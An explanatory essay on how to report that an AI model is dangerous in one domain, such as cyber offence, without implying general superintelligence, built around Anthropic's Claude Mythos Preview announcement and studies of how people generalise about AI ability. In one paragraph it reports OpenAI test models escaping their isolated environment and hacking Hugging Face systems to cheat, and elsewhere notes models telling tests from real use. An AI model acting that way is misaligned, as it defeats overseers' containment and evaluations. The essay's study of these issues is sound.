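# How to say that an AI model is dangerous in one domain without implying general superintelligence

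## What it means for an AI model to be dangerous in one domain

A dangerous-capability finding is a judgement that an AI model has an ability that could cause severe harm, either because someone misuses it or because the model acts on it unprompted. Developers and government evaluators make these judgements one domain at a time, where a domain is a field in which they assess ability and harm separately. According to CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the EU's code of practice for AI must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. A developer may find that its model has become dangerous in cybersecurity while its biology results are weaker, or missing because nobody has run the tests. It then has to announce the cybersecurity finding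 without misleading people about the model's other abilities.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is dangerous in one domain. Testers give it the code of a widely used program, and it finds a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and writes an exploit (a working method of using the flaw to attack). The testers then show it pairs of research proposals and ask which in each pair is better, and it does about as well as chance.

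A model can be strong at multi-step work and weak at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which they held strong views. Another researcher would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but with only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were at the frontier on general tests of multi-step work.

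### What the model can do, what it tends to do, and what follows

The exploit-writing model is a general-purpose model, which the EU's AI Act defines as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts this with a model that only identifies faulty components on a production line. Generality matters because developers do not choose every skill that a general-purpose model picks up. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that developers could unintentionally train models with skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design.

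Their paper also lists what a dangerous cybersecurity capability would include: discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. The model in the example has shown the first two. The test did not show whether it could run an attack from start to finish, so an announcement that it "can carry out cyberattacks" would overstate the result.

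In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the think tank CSIS in 2026, Carter Musheno proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Writing a working exploit for software that hospitals run would meet that standard if attackers had previously lacked the expertise to do so. Solving a puzzle that resembles hacking might not, even if it takes impressive skill.

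A poor test result should be interpreted as carefully as a good one, because testers see only a model's performance on a given occasion, not its underlying competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a definition from philosophers under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the models had used little computation and had no web search, and that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. If that is right, "unremarkable at judging research proposals" may describe the test conditions as much as the model. The same is true of a low score in biology, where a mistake would be far more serious.

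So far this concerns what the model can do. Its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, show why the two need different measurements. With a capability, more is better: a model that can handle hard tasks should usually manage the easier ones. With a propensity, the right amount depends on the situation. Romero and colleagues place a model's tendency, θ, on a scale from −3 to +3 and give each test item a lower and an upper bound. The model should behave as desired when

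b_lower ≤ θ ≤ b_upper

and fail on either side of that band. On risk aversion, for instance, a model can be too reckless for one task and too cautious for another.

The exploit-writing model wrote its exploit because testers asked for one, so the result shows its capability but not whether it has a propensity to attack anything unasked. As the CSIS analysis points out, either can exist without the other, since an obedient model can help a criminal and a disobedient one may lack the skill to do much damage. A model can also have both. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. An announcement that reported only the models' hacking skill would have left out their propensity to use it unasked.

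Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. CSIS pictures it as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are what that actor already has, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and AI adds more of them. The exploit-writing model might add many rungs for a novice and few for a state intelligence service, which can write its own exploits but could perhaps write them faster with the model.

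The size of the uplift also depends on which step the testers measure. In one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about one in three of the other group did, not 4.7 in ten. Someone with a written protocol still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work. In a separate trial, 153 people attempted multi-stage laboratory work, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

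The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A model that writes exploits is a hazard wherever it runs, but the risk is much lower if ten engineers use it on a locked-down server than if anyone can download it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists release strategy, number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders as sources of risk, separately from the model's abilities. Defenders matter because they can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. People who call a model dangerous usually mean that it is a hazard, but many readers will think they are predicting harm.

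### Three situations that "narrow" can describe

The word "narrow" is ambiguous as a description of the danger in the example. It fits a chess engine, a model with uneven abilities, and a model that is strong at nearly everything, and a reader should draw different conclusions from each.

A chess engine is designed only to play chess, so nobody needs to test it for biological knowledge, however well it plays. European regulators try to separate such tools from general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that models specialised for transcription, weather forecasting or gaming fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model even when their training took more than 10²³ computing operations, the guidelines' usual cut-off. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model below the cut-off can still qualify if it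 is general enough. The boundary is less clear in science. Bengio and colleagues count some models that predict the structures of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other tasks such as predicting how proteins interact.

A general-purpose model can also be dangerous in only one domain if its abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. Such a model may excel at difficult tasks and fail at some that look simpler. Its danger is narrow because of how training turned out, and nothing in the design keeps it narrow. Further training, better tools or a more skilful user could improve its performance in the weak areas. A finding that the model is weak in biology therefore applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

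A model can also be strong in nearly every domain and reach a danger level in one of them first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, describes such a model, with state-of-the-art results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and a score of 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Anthropic had a similar problem describing Claude Mythos Preview.

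A broadly strong model could plausibly become dangerous in cybersecurity before biology. An attacker can carry out a whole cyber operation online, and AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A biological weapon also requires materials, a laboratory and hands-on experience, which a model can't supply however capable it is. So a model could be equally good at both subjects but dangerous in only one. The phrase "dangerous in cybersecurity" would then describe the obstacles to harm in each field as much as the model, and it would be wrong to call the model narrow.

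Two test results are not enough to show which of these descriptions fits the exploit-writing model. It is less narrow than a chess engine, since it can at least attempt to judge research proposals. But it might be mediocre at most things, or it might be excellent at most things and poor at judging research proposals, as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol seem to be. Finding out would require at least a capability profile, which lists results by domain and marks the untested domains.

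### Why one domain does not establish general intelligence or superintelligence

Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Both definitions require broad ability, but an exploit test samples only one kind of task, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model meets either definition. Similarly, chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades, but this doesn't imply that they are generally intelligent.

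The point also holds for tests with more ambitious names. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched and surpassed human parity on the benchmark's measure of action efficiency, which is how few steps it needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. The result is notable, and the report limits its claim to that one measure.

A result in one domain can still be some evidence of wider ability. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a large program may draw on planning, persistence and the handling of unexpected obstacles, which are useful elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, and their list includes long-horizon planning alongside cyber offence. A reader who hears about the exploits may therefore reasonably want to know how the model does at other things. The exploits alone don't answer that question,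 and the model's poor showing on research proposals doesn't prove that it is harmless outside cybersecurity.

### Over-generalisation and false reassurance

Someone announcing the finding has to avoid both mistakes. Over-generalisation is inferring from one demonstrated ability that a system has others for which there is no evidence. False reassurance is inferring from a limited danger claim that everything not mentioned is safe. Take a sentence that the developer in the example might publish:

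"Our new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software."

Some readers will take a statement that a model is dangerous in cybersecurity to mean that its developer has built a machine that can outthink people in general. Adding "but its dangerous abilities are confined to cybersecurity" corrects that impression, but it also suggests to hospital and biosecurity officials that the developer has looked at biology and found nothing to worry about. The developer may have done so, or it may have run only a few short tests, or none. Replacing the addition with "and we cannot rule out similar abilities in other fields" removes the reassurance, but some readers will again think the model can outthink people in general.

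Neither addition distinguishes a domain that the developer tested from one that it did not. Even "tested" needs qualifying, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Tests can also be inconclusive, which neither wording conveys well. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would.

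## How the Claude Mythos Preview announcement was made and understood

In April 2026 Anthropic had to make this kind of announcement about Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than Anthropic's earlier models at most kinds of work and much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to only a few dozen organisations and published its reasons. Officials, columnists and security researchers responded within days, so it is possible to compare what the company wrote with what people took it to mean.

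### The leak in March

The public first heard about the model by accident. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported the leak on 26 March in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed off access.

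In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos by far the most powerful model it had developed, with much higher scores than its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It gave cybersecurity special attention, describing the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It warned that a wave of similar models would soon outpace defenders, so it planned to give defenders access to Mythos first. When Nolan asked about the draft, a spokesperson gave the three areas more equal weight. They described a "general purpose model" with advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, and called it a "step change".

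The first headlines focused on the part of this message about general capabilities. *Fortune* led with the step change in capabilities, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) led with the test scores, and neither headline mentioned cybersecurity.

### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April with a launch page, a technical post and a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

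Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the terms of access restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Mythos had broad abilities, but this restriction could easily make it look like a specialised security product. The technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) introduced a general-purpose model that performs "strongly across the board" but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". It said Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On a product page, Anthropic also called the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability".

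The model's hacking skill came with general improvement, not from hacking exercises that Anthropic could perhaps have left out of its training. The next strong coding model from any company will therefore probably have the skill too, which is why Anthropic wanted defenders to start early. The general cause also makes the announcement harder to word, because a reader told about a danger in one domain may well ask what other skills the same improvements produced.

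Anthropic could show little of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw described in the document is serious or even real.

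### Officials and a columnist

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders on 10 April to discuss the same subject.

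So officials understood the danger as one of cybersecurity. The Bloomberg headline includes the urgent summons and "Anthropic's New AI" but not cyberattacks, so someone who saw only the headline would have learned that the government was alarmed, but not about what. Platformer's headline, *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, includes the domain, and the line underneath reports that the company had built "its most dangerous model yet".

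Thomas Friedman wrote in his *New York Times* column, also on 7 April, "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area." Superintelligence requires broad ability, so being superintelligent in one area is close to a contradiction. A reader who remembers only the first half of the sentence will wrongly conclude that general superintelligence is arriving.

Yet Friedman correctly explained, in a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Restraint Constraint*, that the model's hacking ability was a byproduct of its skill at writing code. He over-generalised mainly within cybersecurity, by writing that wide release would let every criminal and terrorist group hack "any major infrastructure system". But the outside testers whose results Anthropic included in the system card found that the model could attack a small company network with weak security from start to finish, and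 that it failed in a simulation of operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The testers did expect it to do better with a larger computing budget.

### The accusation of marketing

Other readers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published on 8 April, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the company had tested the model with sandboxing, a protective feature, turned off. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He felt that "we were played", though he also thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical preparation.

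The next day Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, posted "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", as NewsX reported. Unlike the charge of marketing, the charge of self-delusion implies that Anthropic believed what it wrote.

*Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, made the longest case that little had changed. Newport noted that in 2024 researchers had used GPT-4 to exploit known flaws, and that Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown ones. On a standard cybersecurity benchmark Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. Mythos therefore failed about half as often. But the benchmark measures how well a model reproduces known flaws from a description, and Anthropic's claim of a leap depended more on writing exploits. In a browser test of that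 skill, Mythos succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice, though Marcus's objection about sandboxing applies to that test.

The sceptics relied heavily on an experiment by Aisle, a security company. Aisle gave small, cheap, public models the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had described in its announcement, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. Newport presented this as two findings, one from an Aisle researcher and one from the head of Hugging Face. A reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting Aisle.

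That reader also quoted Aisle's description of its method. Aisle had shown the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, so the results were an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous search. Aisle added that well-designed software could narrow down the code in the same way, but the reader replied that Aisle had not reproduced this step. The reader's argument is stronger, because finding an unknown flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising one in a few lines. Aisle showed that small models can do part of the job that Anthropic's main claim was about.

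The security researcher Bruce Schneier thought that the announcement was publicity and that the danger was real. On 13 April, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier, 2026), he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points uncritically. But he wrote that the people who were panicking were "correct about the problem", even if nobody could predict the timing. He also accepted that the new models could turn flaws into working attacks without human help, and distinguished this from merely finding them. He was harsher in an interview the same month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (Schneier, 2026), where he said the evidence so far suggested that Mythos might not be a step change at all.

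Schneier's most useful criticism came in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), where he and David Lie asked for data on how often Mythos had flagged correct code as faulty. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many false alarms Anthropic had filtered out beforehand. Carlini and colleagues had partly answered the question. They had found no false alarms in their work on memory errors, which an automated tool can confirm, but they gave no rate for everything the model flagged.

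Anthropic's caution made its claims harder to check. Most outsiders could not run the model because Anthropic had restricted access, and they could not examine most of the flaws because Anthropic was withholding details of those not yet fixed. In April, they had little way to tell whether the company was exaggerating. Some people relied on past experience instead. One commenter on Schneier's essay compared the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 warning about its GPT-2 model.

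Anthropic had commercial reasons to publicise Mythos. Nolan found that the leaked files also described a private retreat where European chief executives would try out unreleased Claude capabilities, and Glasswing partners would pay for the model once their credits ran out. The company also gave up sales by keeping its best model from ordinary customers, but this sacrifice was smaller than it seems, since its March draft had described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The motive may have been mixed, but a warning can be both good publicity and correct. Independent tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of the model, are better evidence about the danger than guesses about motive.

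### "Too dangerous to release"

Schneier and Lie wrote that Mythos was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that Anthropic had decided it was "too dangerous to release to the public". Quoted without that reason, the phrase "too dangerous to release" leaves out the domain and makes the danger sound permanent.

The phrase does not appear on the Project Glasswing launch page. Anthropic wrote there that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted its users to deploy models of this class safely and at scale. It first had to develop safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less risky model.

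Anthropic was not entirely consistent about its reason either. In the system card's abstract, it attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and named no domain, but in the introduction it attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. Someone who read only the abstract of the 244-page document could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was holding the model back because it was too capable in general.

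In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it sets formal danger thresholds. Many readers might also assume that a model held back for safety had crossed one of them.

The rest of the card bears this out. Anthropic assessed the model under the policy in four areas, and cybersecurity was not one of them:

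- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold. It applied strong safeguards anyway and judged the remaining risk very low but not negligible.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic judged that the model did not pass the threshold, because of its limits in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. It expected the risk to stay low even with a general release.
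- **Misaligned behaviour by the model itself.** Anthropic judged the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- **Automated research.** Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". In its policy, "catastrophic" refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so a serious cybersecurity danger can fall below that level. The policy therefore did not require the limited release that Anthropic chose. By contrast, OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" for cybersecurity under its own formal framework in February, as Nolan noted.

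Most commentators correctly assumed that Anthropic had chosen to limit the release. Friedman called it restraint, the sceptics called it publicity, and Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about whose systems to defend first. Hassett, however, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". On its launch page, Anthropic mentioned discussions with US officials but no such agreement. None of these people described the limited release as the result of a formal threshold.

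People did not trust Anthropic's choice just because it was right. Outsiders can check a threshold decision against the published threshold, but Anthropic had published no cybersecurity criterion to check this decision against, so it was easier for them to argue about the company's motives.

### The June release

By early June Anthropic had published a progress report on Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was pleased that the partners were finding many flaws but thought it strange that almost none had been patched. He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The low repair rate might reflect overloaded maintainers more than poor findings, but Anthropic had not released the details needed to tell.

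On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. The release followed the plan on the launch page, but it would have looked like a complete reversal within about two months to anyone who had taken "too dangerous to release" literally. The biology and chemistry filters might also have surprised people who had heard only about hacking in April, although Anthropic had described safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in the system card.

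Ordinary users could test the part of Anthropic's description that concerned general ability once they had Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Fable 5 the best publicly available model and noticed a step change in its usefulness. His examples were comments on his drafts and work on a browser extension, both unrelated to hacking.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and restored access to both models on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes LeCun comparing the ban to a ban on the printing press. By October, according to an update on the Glasswing page, Anthropic was offering security professionals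 three tiers of access to its advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

### How common the superintelligence reading was

Sorting the published reactions, including two not yet described, gives a rough idea of how often people took the announcement to mean general superintelligence. Tsai's *Mythos and Glasswing* quotes the security analyst Rich Mogull, who would have liked to downplay the announcements but considered them "very big deals". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is unusual because it reports both parts of Anthropic's message, that the model broadly outperformed Opus 4.6 and that it was "strikingly capable" of exploiting flaws.

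| Date (2026) | Source | What it emphasised | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Nolan | "Step change" in capabilities | General improvement |
| 27 March | The Decoder | Much higher test scores | General improvement |
| 7 April | Friedman, quoted by Newport | "Superintelligent", "at least in this area" | Superintelligence, limited to one area |
| April | Platformer | Worried cybersecurity experts | Cyber danger |
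| 8 April | Marcus | "Overblown" | Exaggeration |
| 9 April | LeCun, quoted by NewsX | "Self-delusion" | Exaggeration |
| 10 April | Bloomberg | Greater cyber risk for banks | Cyber danger |
| 13 April | Hassett, quoted by Claims Journal | "The cyber risks" | Cyber danger |
| 13 April | Schneier | "PR play", real problem | Exaggeration and cyber danger |
| April | Schneier | "Marketing hype" | Exaggeration |
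| April | Newport | Incremental progress | Exaggeration |
| April | Mogull, quoted by Tsai | "Very big deals" for security | Cyber danger |
| April | *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* | Better overall, striking at cyber | Cyber danger |
| 17 April | Schneier and Lie | Hacking ability, too little data | Cyber danger |
| 8 June | Schneier | "Fantastic PR move" | Exaggeration |

The superintelligence reading was rarer than the cyber-danger and exaggeration readings. It appears once in 15 items, with a qualification, while each of the other two appears several times. The general-improvement reading appears twice, both times before the announcement. The sample is small and favours prominent writers, and Schneier accounts for four of the items. Other coverage was vague. Newport mentions a major outlet that asked in a headline whether Mythos was an "AI nightmare waiting to happen",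 which could refer to many kinds of danger.

These reactions also come from people who write or speak in public, so they don't show how many others had heard of the model or what they believed about it. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from Newport, who talked to people frightened by Friedman's column. They tended to think that the ability to find and exploit flaws was entirely new and had appeared in Mythos unexpectedly. They were wrong about the history of that skill, but Newport did not report that any of them thought Mythos could outthink people in general.

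## Why one dangerous skill is read as general power or dismissed as hype

People who hear that a model can write exploits seldom see its other test results, so they have to guess what else it can do. They may go by what the same skill would suggest about a person, by how the news makes them feel, or by how journalists present it. These habits could lead one reader to expect a machine that is generally smarter than people and another to decide that the developer is exaggerating. Researchers have tested some of these habits in how people judge AI, and others only in how they judge hazards such as nuclear power and influenza.

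### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Someone who can solve difficult equations can almost certainly add up a shopping bill. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, which they call "human projection". In their model, an observer believes that the chance of success at a task rises with ability and falls with how hard the task is for humans. The observer therefore takes success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

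Some invented numbers show how far a single result can move such an observer. Suppose she thinks an AI model is equally likely to be able or weak. She expects an able model to pass 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a weak model to pass 90% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If the model passes a hard task, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) raises her belief that it is able from 50% to

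(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 91%.

If it fails an easy task instead, her belief falls to about 9%. Passing an easy task would hardly change her belief, because she expects even a weak model to pass.

Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program is hard for almost everyone, so a person who reads an announcement that an AI model has done it would be more likely to believe the model is generally capable. If she then saw the same model fail to count the letters in a word, she might well dismiss the announcement. Reasoning from one task to general ability can produce either reaction, depending on which result she sees last or trusts more.

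Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT, but participants still expected it to do worse on them. A problem's difficulty for people lowered participants' predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as for another person. Participants also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and gained more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

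In a further experiment, participants chose repeatedly between a human and an AI for two sets of problems. The human was better at the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI was much better at the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the human for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. When the AI had a name and a chatty presentation, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the difference was about 20 people against 9. Still, some people who had seen dozens of results treated the AI's strength in one area as strength in both.

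Strange mistakes can cause the opposite error, leading people to dismiss a capable system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that answered most questions well. Among parents who saw it misunderstand questions in ways no person would, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw it make more humanlike mistakes.

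A later experiment did not find the same pattern in what people would pay to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and making one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, for a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid from $0.27 to $0.21. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

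The two studies may be compatible. Anthis and colleagues suggest that their participants could easily learn where the tool failed, and that people accept an unhuman pattern of skill when it is predictable. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. The researchers did find that errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on harder ones, but this was a secondary measure. They also used only one kind of task, so they didn't test whether success at diagrams would make people expect success at something unrelated.

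For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements over 79 tasks, from chemistry to moral reasoning. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. This suggests that people often treat two subjects as unrelated and do not automatically over-generalise. However, one quiz answer is a much weaker signal than a developer's warning about exploits.

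People were more likely to revise their estimates after a failure than after a success. Vafa and colleagues trained a statistical model on participants' responses, and it estimated a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If people treat news about AI in the same way, an embarrassing mistake may lower their estimates of a system's other abilities more often than an impressive feat raises them. In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants also predicted other people's success more reliably than a language model's. The models tested included GPT-4 and are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, though the way people generalise may have changed less.

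There is some evidence that even experienced AI users project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose, and experienced users were no more accurate. Because the experiment tested preferences, it bears more on propensity than on ability. A reader who projects in this way might assume that a model that is skilled at hacking also has the motives of a human hacker.

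### Expecting an AI's abilities to rise and fall together

People may also think of an AI as having one general level of ability. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). They had 203 people each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers matched the AI and human partners to be about equally accurate on each topic.

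Before seeing any results, participants expected the AI to get three more questions right than they had, and expected another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw results after every set adjusted their estimates quickly at first, but by the end they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate human. They also expected the AI's scores on different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. After the first round, participants paired with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated it.

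Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Their experiment is probably the closest evidence that people go from "it can hack" to "it can do anything". However, participants did notice some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. The experiment also took place in January 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots.

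Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar effect in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying order. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants estimated its accuracy before and after each of ten trials per task.

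Participants' impressions of the assistant partly carried over from one task to the next. If one person's estimate of its accuracy at the end of a task was ten points higher than another's, the first person's initial estimate for the next task was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, but some of it could be sensible if an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others.

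Participants also revised their estimates too little, moving about five points when Bayes' rule justified ten. This may also help explain why some people dismiss a dangerous skill as hype. If they already think AI companies exaggerate, good evidence of danger might leave them mostly unconvinced. AI's failures might likewise do little to change the minds of people who start out in awe of it.

In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported a similar pattern in judgements of people. Army officers had rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, but the ratings were too alike to be independent. The officers seemed to form an overall impression of each man and let it affect every rating. Thorndike called this the halo effect. The way beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another looks much the same, but Kelly and Biswas measured beliefs about accuracy, not a general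 sense that the AI was good or bad.

Impressions can also spread from one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw one AI behave harmfully and then distrusted AI systems in general, more than they distrusted people in general after seeing one person do the same. Announcing that one model is dangerous could therefore affect what people think of other models.

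### Feeling, dread and unfamiliarity

People can also judge a technology's risks and benefits from their overall feeling about it instead of assessing each separately. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues called this the affect heuristic in a 2000 paper. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The other judgement tended to move in the opposite direction, so people told of high benefits saw lower risks. The two judgements were also more strongly inversely related when people had to answer quickly.

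The affect heuristic predicts that people who come to see an AI model as riskier after a warning will also see it as less useful, but not that they will think it more intelligent. A frightened reader might conclude that the model is bad in every way, including at its job, while a reader impressed by its usefulness to defenders might underestimate its danger. The heuristic therefore explains sweeping approval or disapproval of AI better than it explains a belief in superintelligence.

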